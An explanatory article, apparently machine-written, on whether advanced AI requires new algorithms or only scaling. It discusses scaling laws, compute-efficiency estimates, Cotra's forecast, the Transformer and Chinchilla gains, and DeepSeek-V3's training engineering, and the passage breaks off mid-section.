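# Does advanced AI need new algorithms, or only the changes that let known methods scale?

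## What scaling is, and two kinds of algorithmic progress

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a known method by training a larger model on more data with more computation. Much of the progress in language models since 2020 came from scaling, as developers kept broadly similar designs and spent far more money on the chips to train them. Over the same years, researchers also changed the methods. Many of their changes made a familiar technique cheaper, or kept it working when training runs grew to many times their former size. Others gave systems new abilities, such as working through a long problem step by step before answering. Advanced AI may require further new abilities, and a common candidate is a memory that lasts for months. Forecasters disagree over whether such abilities are necessary and whether waiting for them would delay advanced AI.

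### Training, weights and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable every possible next token is. Training runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model's output depends on them and on the contents of its context window. The context window is the amount of text or other input, counted in tokens, that the model can process at once.

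A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

Developers pay because the return is fairly predictable. When researchers train the same design at many sizes, the average prediction error (the "loss") falls along a smooth curve, which in its simplest form is

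L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Since b is a small number, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by the same modest percentage. Such a curve is a scaling law. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gave these laws in 2022 as one reason for treating compute as the main bottleneck. Another was the record: training compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms had grown 44-fold since 2012. A scaling law predicts average error and leaves open which skills come with it, so a developer can know the loss of the next model quite well beforehand and still misjudge what it will be able to do.

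### Compute-efficiency gains and effective compute

A better algorithm shifts the curve. The compute-efficiency gain of a new method is the number of times less training compute it needs to match an old method's performance:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expressing the same idea in terms of cost. With a twofold gain, reaching a given score on a coding test costs $5 million instead of $10 million.

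Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-efficiency gain. A developer who uses ten times the compute with a method three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute, because the old method would have needed thirty times the original compute to do as well. The measure is convenient for forecasters because it lets them put chips, money and ideas on a single scale.

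The multiplication assumes that the gain is the same at every size of training run, but Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that an innovation's gain can also grow with compute. The leading example is the switch to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The formula also fits poorly with distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho cites, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model BERT for about 3% of its training compute, which the formula counts as a gain of more than thirtyfold. But somebody had to train BERT first, and distillation reduces the compute needed to match a level developers have already reached without raising the highest level they can reach.

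### What a change does, and how big it is

Two kinds of algorithmic progress bear on whether scaling is enough. A low-level change is an algorithmic or engineering change that makes a familiar technique more efficient or keeps it working at larger scale. If a new training procedure reaches the same error in half the steps, a developer without it could have matched the result by buying twice as many chips. A higher-level innovation gives a system an ability that the familiar technique did not supply at any practical scale. For example, a model whose training text stops in June has no information about July. Connecting it to a search engine gives it access to that information, which more training on the same text cannot do.

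The formula for the compute-efficiency gain distinguishes the two kinds of algorithmic progress. It divides the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance by the compute the new method needs. Both amounts exist for a low-level change, but for a higher-level innovation the old method either can't reach that level with any amount of compute or would need more than anyone could supply.

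Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a different distinction in 2020. Her draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, became the best-known AI forecast of its period. It separates incremental progress, which comes from steadily improving architectures and learning algorithms, from the chance of "breakthrough" progress. A breakthrough takes the difficulty of training a sufficiently powerful model from "astronomically large" or "impossible" down to "broadly feasible". Scott Alexander reprints the passage in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

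Her division is based on how large a step is and how far it departs from the trend. It overlaps with the distinction between low-level and higher-level progress, since a method that makes an impossible training run feasible supplies something that was out of reach at any practical scale. But the two distinctions don't always match. Amodei says that AI companies occasionally find a single change worth a factor of ten. Such a change is a big surprise, but it is still low-level if it only reduces the compute needed for the same performance. The search engine is the opposite case. The engineering is modest and nobody would call it a breakthrough, but it supplies an ability that a bigger training run would not. A forecaster who watches only for dramatic discoveries could therefore miss an important new ability built from familiar parts.

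### Byrnes's five categories

In February 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sorted the algorithmic progress in language models into five categories by the type of work involved. He says he is not an expert in training such models, and his estimates of the categories' sizes are rough. The last column of the table, added here, shows where each category falls between low-level and higher-level.

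| Category | What it contains | Size, by Byrnes's estimate | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Model architecture, training procedures, ways of splitting text into tokens | Apart from the Transformer with well-chosen settings, probably under tenfold from 2018 to 2026, or about 30% a year | Low-level |
| Long-context methods | Ways to cut the memory that long inputs take up, and to train for them cheaply | Very important; no figure | Low-level in mechanism, sometimes higher-level in effect |
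| Optimisations | Fitting the training run to particular chips and sizes | Large against a crude starting point, but with a ceiling | Low-level |
| Data | Material by paid experts, machine-written text, distillation, filtering | Important; no overall figure | Mostly low-level |
| Changes not measurable as efficiency | Training on human feedback, training to reason at length, images and sound, tools | No figure | Mostly higher-level |

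In an earlier version of the post, he estimated the gain from the core algorithm at three to five times, on top of the gains from the Transformer and one later correction to the balance between model size and data. He raised the figure to ten after readers replied that recent open models contain dozens of techniques he had not counted, one of them worth about a factor of two alone.

Long-context methods are hard to classify. The original Transformer could in principle process an input of any length, but beyond a fairly short one, its memory demands left the chips almost idle. The methods that removed this obstacle are efficiency improvements, so by mechanism they belong with the low-level changes. But they made tasks practical, such as processing a whole book at once, that users of earlier models could not do at any reasonable price. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how much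 importance one gives to practicality, and no definition settles that in advance.

Data mostly reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance, but its contribution can't always be separated from that of algorithms. A commenter on Byrnes's post observed that the practice problems developers now use to train models to reason would be worthless without the training method that lets models learn from them.

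The same commenter disputed the last category altogether. He argued that training on human feedback and training to reason can be measured as efficiency gains, because a small model with such training can match a larger one without it. Ho's survey offers some support, since it includes an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on mathematics and science benchmarks. But the commenter also held that training to reason made advanced mathematics and programming possible when they had been far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Both claims can be true, because the tenfold figure covers only problems that the older method could also solve with more compute, not those it couldn't solve with any amount of compute available.

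A small experiment illustrates the blind spot. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in early 2019. Seven years later, his own project, nanochat, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests, only as a plausibility check, that the 600 might break down into 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for the core algorithm, 2.5 for optimisations and 8 for better data. Long-context methods and the last category could hardly appear in this breakdown, because Karpathy's comparison holds performance at the level of GPT-2 and so registers only cheaper ways of reaching it. Every estimate of a compute-efficiency gain shares this limitation, so such estimates capture low-level changes well but higher-level innovations poorly.

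### The critical path

In project planning, the critical path is the set of steps whose delay would delay the final result. Here the final result is a stated level of AI capability, such as doing the job of a remote office worker. A step can be necessary without being on the critical path. Suppose such a system needs both a training run that no company can afford before 2032 and a method of long-term memory that researchers will find in 2029. The memory research could take two years longer without delaying the system. If researchers don't find the method until 2035, the system is delayed by three years, and memory is on the critical path.

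Three questions help to establish whether an innovation was on it.

- **Would scaling have stalled without the change?** If developers could have gone on by paying more, the change saved money and perhaps time. If larger runs would have failed or stopped improving, progress depended on it.
- **Did it supply an ability that more compute would not?** This is the test for a higher-level innovation, and it calls for evidence about what the older method did as developers scaled it up.
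- **Did a forecast milestone have to wait for it?** Here the dates count. An ability that arrived before the other ingredients were ready held nothing up, however necessary it was.

The answers can differ. A modest engineering fix can be on the critical path if scaling would have stopped without it. If a striking new ability came early or the milestone did not require it, it can be off the path.

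Many algorithms that succeeded in the deep-learning era were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them, as Epoch AI's 2022 summary notes. Ho suspects the same of training on human feedback and training to reason, which would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4. In hindsight, such a method looks like the breakthrough, even though the main thing missing was compute. This makes the critical path harder to infer from the historical record, because a method may start to work long after someone could have thought of it.

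### What happened to Cotra's forecast

If advanced AI still needs only low-level changes, forecasters can estimate when it will arrive by extrapolating measurable trends in spending on compute, the price of compute and algorithmic efficiency until their combined effect is large enough to train it. Cotra's report is the standard example. She wanted to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, which she defined as AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of about twenty-five. As a proxy, she estimated when some project could afford the compute to train a single model with that effect.

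Cotra estimated the requirement by comparing it with biological quantities, including the computation a human brain performs by adulthood and the computation evolution performed in the nervous systems of all animals. Her uncertainty spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, as she told Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. The median date was about 2050.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They measured how much compute image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep-learning boom. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra thought this rate too fast for a transformative model, because researchers had no such model to practise on, as they had with a narrow, well-defined test, and because it might need progress on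 several separate problems at once. She therefore assumed that efficiency would double every two to three years, or grow about 30% a year. She wrote in the report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and in the note released with it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020), she called her numbers "very much in flux".

Later estimates put the rate of algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. A simplified calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on this rate. Alexander describes a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude, starting from GPT-3. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years and spending to double every two years after 2025, so affordable compute grows about 1.9-fold a year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year and closes the gap in 31 years, in 2051. With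 threefold algorithmic progress, it grows 5.6-fold a year and closes the gap in 16 years, in 2036. The calculation ignores her upper limits on each trend and the faster growth in spending she expected before 2025. Tom Davidson published a successor to her model in 2023. The analyst John Crox later put Epoch AI's figures for compute and algorithms into it and, by Alexander's account, got a date of 2030.

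The threefold rate is very uncertain. The study behind it gives a 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, and Ho, one of its authors, now guesses tenfold, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold. These figures include better data and gains that grow with scale, as well as the invention of algorithms. Byrnes estimates that the core learning algorithm alone improves by about 30% a year, the same rate Cotra assumed for all the categories together. If he is right, her figure was reasonable for one category of progress but left out most of the others. A forecaster who only wants a date can combine the categories, but predicting whether the trend will last requires separating them, because gains that depend on rising compute end when compute stops rising.

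So the forecast was wrong about steady progress, the kind that follows a trend. Breakthroughs are harder to include in such a model. Cotra's projection assumed that algorithmic progress would continue on a "business-as-usual" path. Davidson's model went further. As Open Philanthropy describes it, all algorithmic progress counts as additional effective compute, and human-level AI comes from improving and scaling the current approach.

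Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, attacked that assumption in 2021. He thought that a scaled-up GPT would probably stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, and that if human-level AI arrived in 2040, it would come by a route nobody yet knew. In that case, the model's compute requirement is for a machine that no one will build. Karnofsky (2021), then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued on its behalf in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report estimated when one expensive route would become affordable, and did not depend on deep learning being the final method. He called the result a "soft upper bound" because human-level AI would arrive earlier if somebody found a cheaper route first.

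The reply works only if the expensive route reaches the goal. If that route lacks a necessary ability, the date it becomes affordable does not limit when the goal will be reached, and the forecaster has to estimate separately, without a trend line, when researchers will find the missing method. Yudkowsky's specific prediction has fared badly so far. Language models improved well past the point where he expected them to level off, and Alexander, writing in 2026, saw no paradigm change since the forecast. Alexander did see one bend in the trend, around 2024, when developers began to have models reason at length before answering, but he judged it too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

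## The switch to the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trace most of the algorithmic progress in language models to the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer. They find that the Transformer's advantage grows with training compute. Forecasters usually treat algorithmic progress as a stream of improvements that arrives at some rate per year. If they are right about the Transformer, part of that apparent progress comes from increased spending on compute rather than from new ideas.

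### How the two designs process text

An LSTM (long short-term memory) processes text one token at a time, carrying a state, a fixed-length list of numbers, from each token to the next. At each step, it uses the new token and the old state to calculate how much of each number to keep, what to add, and what to use for predicting the next token. If the prediction after token 1,000 depends on token 10, the relevant information has to stay in the state through 990 updates. The steps must also run in order, because the state after token 999 is an input to the calculation for token 1,000.

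Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017. It has no running state. For every token it computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. It then compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, and mixes their values in proportion to how well they match:

output for token i = sum over j of s_ij × v_j, where s_ij is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

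Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, d is the number of entries in a key, and the shares s_ij add up to one. This operation, called attention, connects token 10 directly to token 1,000. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so attention can also run for all tokens at once. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

Processing tokens in parallel keeps the chips busy, so a developer can carry out far more operations per day. This made large training runs practical, but the speedup doesn't show up in a count of FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues measure an additional gain. For the same number of FLOP, a Transformer reaches a lower loss than an LSTM, and its lead widens as training runs grow. A likely reason is that a larger Transformer can learn more relations between distant words, while an LSTM has to carry all of them in its limited state.

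No theory predicts the size of this effect, and earlier experiments gave conflicting results. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech. But Yamini Bansal and colleagues found little difference between designs in a 2022 study of machine translation.

### The Chinchilla correction

Developers using the Transformer still had to decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so many combinations of N and D use the same compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175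 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the loss with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited training. For a fixed C, the lowest loss comes from increasing N in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). α and β turned out to be nearly equal, so N and D should each grow roughly as the square root of C. With ten times the compute, the model and the amount of text should each be about 3.2 times as large.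 The ratio of tokens to weights therefore stays almost constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this at greater length. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight.

To test the formula, the DeepMind team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

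Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier mistake partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, so short runs stopped before their steps had become small and gave worse results than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Most of the team's models were also very small.

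Following the old rule wastes more compute at larger scales because its recommendations move further from those of the new one. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the old rule calls for a model 166 times as large and 5.8 times as much text, while the new one calls for 32 times as much of each. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of leading models in 2023 and nearly 10 at that of 2025. It is still a low-level change. A developer who kept to the old rule would also have got better models from more compute, but would have needed more of it to reach the same performance.

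Later work supports the correction but makes the ratio of 20 less important. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) notes that other groups also found roughly equal scaling, though one found that better text lowers the ideal ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often deliberately train smaller models on far more text than the formula recommends. This wastes some training compute but makes the models cheaper to run for millions of users.

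### Explaining a 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho's team collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the effective amounts of data and weights grow by a fixed percentage each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it would have fallen about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. They call this a naive extrapolation, and no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

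The equation makes the gain depend on the date alone, although compute was rising over the same years. If a method's advantage grows with compute, much of that growth will appear as an effect of the date. Ho and colleagues also tried a separate term for the Transformer, but gave it the form of a fixed percentage off the loss, which allows almost no growth with scale. They got a gain of 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10^25 (95% range 3.3 to 45.7).

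Gundlach and colleagues trained models instead. They started with ablations, replacing one modern component at a time with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Their test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

| Newer component | What it affects | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
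| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | The rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of the original method | How the model represents the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | A function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the steps shrink during training | Under 1.05 |

Even these modest gains combine to less than their product. The team replaced four of the components at once to recreate something close to the 2017 Transformer. Multiplying the separate results gave an expected gap of 3.55-fold, but the measured gap was 1.33-fold. Researchers adapt the parts of a design to one another, so an old part may do worse in a new model than it did in models of its time. Forecasters who multiply published gains together will therefore overestimate progress.

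At this small scale, all the changes from an LSTM to a modern Transformer together gave a 7.9-fold gain. The team could not test some other improvements, such as better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Including published estimates for these brings the total to somewhere under 100-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

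In the scaling experiments, the team trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million weights and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and plotted loss against compute. The Transformer's curve was steeper than the LSTM's, so its advantage grew with compute. The curves for the modern Transformer and the imitation of the 2017 one were nearly parallel, so the later refinements gave roughly the same small gain at every scale tested.

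The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for leading models in 2023. The latest version of the paper accounts for a gain of about 3,360-fold, the product of 352 for the switch from the LSTM, 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for everything whose gain stays constant. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the switch accounts for about 72% of the total, the Chinchilla correction for 16% and the rest for 12%. The first version had 725 for the switch and 6,930 in total, and Gundlach and colleagues still give 6,930 in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference. The revision halves the total but hardly changes the shares. The new total is smaller than the 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5.

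### Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP

The growth of the gain follows from the scaling laws. Suppose each design has its own curve L = a × C^(−b), after subtracting the error that no model can remove. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute the LSTM needs gives

gain = k × C^p, where p = (b for the Transformer ÷ b for the LSTM) − 1

and k is a constant. The power p is zero if the curves are parallel. Two measurements at different scales are enough to estimate it. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, reads the first version of the paper as showing 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The gain grew 4.1-fold while compute grew thirtyfold, so p = log 4.1 ÷ log 30, or 0.42. Between 10^15 and 10^23 FLOP, compute grows by eight factors of ten and the gain by 10^(8 × 0.42), about 2,300. Multiplied by 6.3, that comes to about 14,000. A power of 0.35 would give only about 4,000.

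Small differences in the inputs therefore matter a lot. The paper gives the two gains at losses of 5.3 and 4.4, and its latest version raises the gains to 7.9 and 29. The compute for the larger measurement is also open to interpretation. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts it at about 10^17 FLOP.

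| Reading of the experiment | Smaller scale | Larger scale | Power | Gain at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, as read by Epoch AI | 6.3 at 10^15 | 26 at 3 × 10^16 | 0.42 | about 14,000 |
| Latest version, same compute | 7.9 at 10^15 | 29 at 3 × 10^16 | 0.38 | about 9,000 |
| First version, as read by Forethought | 6 at 10^15 | 28 at 10^17 | 0.33 | about 2,800 |

The last two columns are calculated from two points, whereas the paper's own fit uses many more. The paper's latest total implies a power of roughly a third, towards the bottom of the table. When the team varied its assumptions, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

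These figures rest on thin evidence. As Ho points out, the experiments ran from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTMs stayed below 10^17, so the estimate extends the LSTM curve by at least five orders of magnitude. In the first version, the team fitted its curves only to results above 10^16 FLOP, so the LSTM's slope is based on less than one order of magnitude of compute.

The comparison could also be unfair to the LSTM, which researchers have never tuned at large scale as thoroughly as the Transformer. Changing only the dropout setting, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, cut the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The team also left out LSTM variants developed after 2018. But every training text was only 128 tokens long, and Transformers probably have a larger advantage on long texts, so the experiment may understate the gap.

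Gundlach and colleagues cite a rough check at intermediate scale from a group at the University of Chicago's XLab, which put the Transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold around 10^19 FLOP. The line with a power of 0.42 gives nearly 300-fold there, and the one with 0.33 gives about 130-fold. Both are too high if the Chicago estimate is right. But that estimate is still well above 7.9-fold, so it supports a gain that grows with compute, though it casts doubt on the steepest estimates of that growth.

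### A separate question from the kind of change

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) calls an innovation compute-independent if it already helps small models, and compute-dependent if it helps only with a lot of compute. He and his colleagues in the Chicago group looked at which techniques survived successive generations of models, and tested several of them on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights, about a ninth of the full size.

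Three compute-independent techniques together produced a gain of about 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, produced no training gain at this size. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, nearly all of it from the Transformer and its derivatives.

Josephson's experiment used one size of model, so it could not show how gains change with scale, and his classification relies on published accounts. His figure of 3.5 is not directly comparable with the 1.33 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because the two figures cover different sets of changes and one of his three techniques, FlashAttention, saves time without reducing the number of operations. The two-way division fits the Transformer badly, since Gundlach and colleagues found a 7.9-fold advantage in models far smaller than Josephson's,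 and that advantage grew with scale. Josephson accepts that compute dependence is a matter of degree.

Whether a gain grows with compute is a different question from whether a change is low-level or higher-level, and all four combinations can occur.

| | Benefit stays about the same | Benefit grows with compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-level** | A better activation function | The Chinchilla correction |
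| **Higher-level** | Connecting a model to a search engine | Training to reason at length, probably |

A search engine helps any model that can use the results, large or small. Training a model to reason reinforces its successful attempts, so the model must already succeed some of the time. Forethought thinks it rather likely that the benefit of this training grows strongly with scale, but finds no conclusive evidence.

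The Transformer is a low-level change by its mechanism, because an LSTM with enough compute could in principle reach the same loss. But to match a Transformer trained with 10^26 FLOP, about the size of a large current run, an LSTM would need nearly 30,000 times as much compute, even on the shallowest line in the table of extrapolations, and nobody could buy that much. The figure comes from extending the curve even further, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands before the LSTM became a practical alternative. A low-level change can thus become necessary for advanced AI if its advantage keeps growing with scale.

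It is harder to say how long progress would have been delayed without the Transformer, because researchers would have kept improving the LSTM of 2012 or found another design. Forethought adds that methods whose advantage grows with scale become easier to find as compute increases. If researchers had reached 2026 without the Transformer, even a badly built version might beat an LSTM a hundredfold, and they could hardly overlook it. But Gundlach and colleagues stress that in small experiments such a method may look unremarkable, or even harmful, so researchers without much compute can miss it. This also affects whether automated researchers could make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips.

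### How much of the progress was data

Neither the ablations nor the scaling experiments varied the training text. Ho and colleagues could not separate its effect either, since a model that needs less text to reach the same loss may have a better algorithm or better text. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of the progress has come from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and machine-written text that targets the skills they want, and they spend billions on it. Surge AI, one supplier of such data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

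Ho finds the argument plausible because model designs changed so little. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. At his guess of tenfold progress a year, it should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. Capabilities also improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, but a gain that depends on rising compute cannot. He remains unsure that better data explains the rest, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and machine-written text and still found very fast progress.

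*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in 2026 on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, directly measured the contributions of better data and better training recipes. It took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. It compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts are not comparable. At the largest budget, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold product of the separate gains.

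This result need not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because the two studies hardly overlap. The recipe for 2019 was GPT-2's, which already used a Transformer, so the experiment left out the switch from the LSTM. The experimenters also found the best balance of model size and data for every combination, which gave even the oldest recipe the benefit of the Chinchilla correction. These two choices excluded the two largest items in Gundlach and colleagues' total. The experiment measured progress among Transformers at a small scale, where Gundlach and colleagues also found that changes to the model had brought little improvement.

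Carefully chosen data may matter less at the frontier. The experimenters suggest that a small model gains a lot from it because its capacity is limited, while a large model can learn from almost any text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until using all the text was best. Forethought also cites later work on mixture-of-experts models, which Gundlach and colleagues had counted as a constant twofold gain. One estimate puts the gain at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another at 20-fold at 10^20, and in both it grows with compute. These corrections would attribute less of the progress in large models to data and more to designs whose advantage grows with scale, but nobody has run the experiment that would settle this at that size.

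The overall rate of algorithmic progress is as uncertain as its causes. The estimates Ho collected for Epoch AI run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year once their error ranges are included. The researcher Parker Whitfill has criticised the common assumption that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Those with more compute may also have better methods, and correcting for this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower than Ho's earlier work suggested. A direct comparison of two models implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU.

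Three well-known estimates put the halving time at eight, seven and a half, and six months, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one of them concerns the cost of running models, and only the other two concern the cost of training them. Estimates for training also leave out most of the gains from work done after the initial training on text, including training to reason, because developers publish too little about how much compute that work takes.

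For a forecaster, the size of the training run matters as much as the yearly rate of efficiency gains. Forethought calculates from the first version of the paper that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for a developer whose compute grew with the frontier, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

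## Keeping very large training runs efficient

A developer whose compute grows with the frontier gets the full benefit of a method like the Transformer only if the additional chips do useful work. In a large cluster, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips. FLOP utilisation is the share of a cluster's theoretical top speed that goes into training the model. It tends to fall as clusters grow, and engineers do a lot of low-level work to keep it high.

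The Chinese company DeepSeek described such work in unusual detail in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips.

### Splitting the model across machines

The main part of the training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 300 years on a single chip. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of more than eight H800 chips. The developer therefore has to divide both the work and the model across many chips.

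The simplest way to divide the work is to give each group of chips its own copy of the model. The groups process different text and combine their weight adjustments after every step. When a copy is too large for one chip, engineers can place successive layers on different chips and pass the data from one to the next. This is called pipeline parallelism, and DeepSeek used it with 16 stages.

DeepSeek also had to divide the layers, because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's weights, which saves a lot of computation. But a layer's experts are spread across 64 chips in eight machines, so each token's data has to travel to the chosen experts and back in every one of these layers.

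Both divisions leave chips idle. In a pipeline, the last stage has nothing to do until the first data arrives, and the first stage runs out of work before the last. If a forward pass through one stage takes one unit of time and the backward pass, which calculates the weight adjustments, takes two, the standard schedule for a 16-stage pipeline leaves each chip idle for (16 − 1) × 3 = 45 units per training step. Traffic between experts was a bigger problem, since DeepSeek reports that communication took about as long as computation.

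DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe to reduce this idle time. It pairs the forward pass of one batch of text with the backward pass of another, so that a chip computes for one while it exchanges data for the other. Nearly all the communication then happens during computation, and on the same assumptions the idle time falls from 45 units to about 14. DualPipe also feeds data in from both ends of the pipeline, which requires two copies of the weights. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that feeding from both ends later proved unnecessary.

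The engineers adapted the router to the network as well. Links inside an eight-chip machine carried 160 gigabytes a second, but links between machines carried only 50. DeepSeek therefore sent each token to at most four machines. The token's data crossed the slow links once per machine, and the fast links then distributed it to the right chips.

### Arithmetic with fewer bits

A chip works faster on numbers with fewer bits. Developers had usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of the heavy calculation with 8-bit numbers. In theory this doubles the speed, and it also reduces memory use and data traffic.

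An eight-bit number can take at most 256 values. Before a calculation, the software rescales the numbers so that the largest one fits into the available range. If one number is far larger than the rest, rescaling shrinks the others towards zero and their differences disappear. DeepSeek limited this loss by rescaling small groups separately, 128 numbers at a time for the data passing through the network.

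Adding up the results caused a second error. The H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision while summing 8-bit products, and in a test with sums of 4,096 terms the error reached almost 2%. The engineers therefore moved the running total to 32-bit storage after every 128 terms. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and the attention operation, at higher precision. DeepSeek trained two smaller models with this scheme on about a trillion tokens each, and their loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit versions' loss.

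### Unbalanced routing and loss spikes

A router can also learn to send most tokens to a few popular experts. The chips that hold those experts then become a bottleneck, and the other experts learn little. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek-V3 instead adds a small correction to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the software lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

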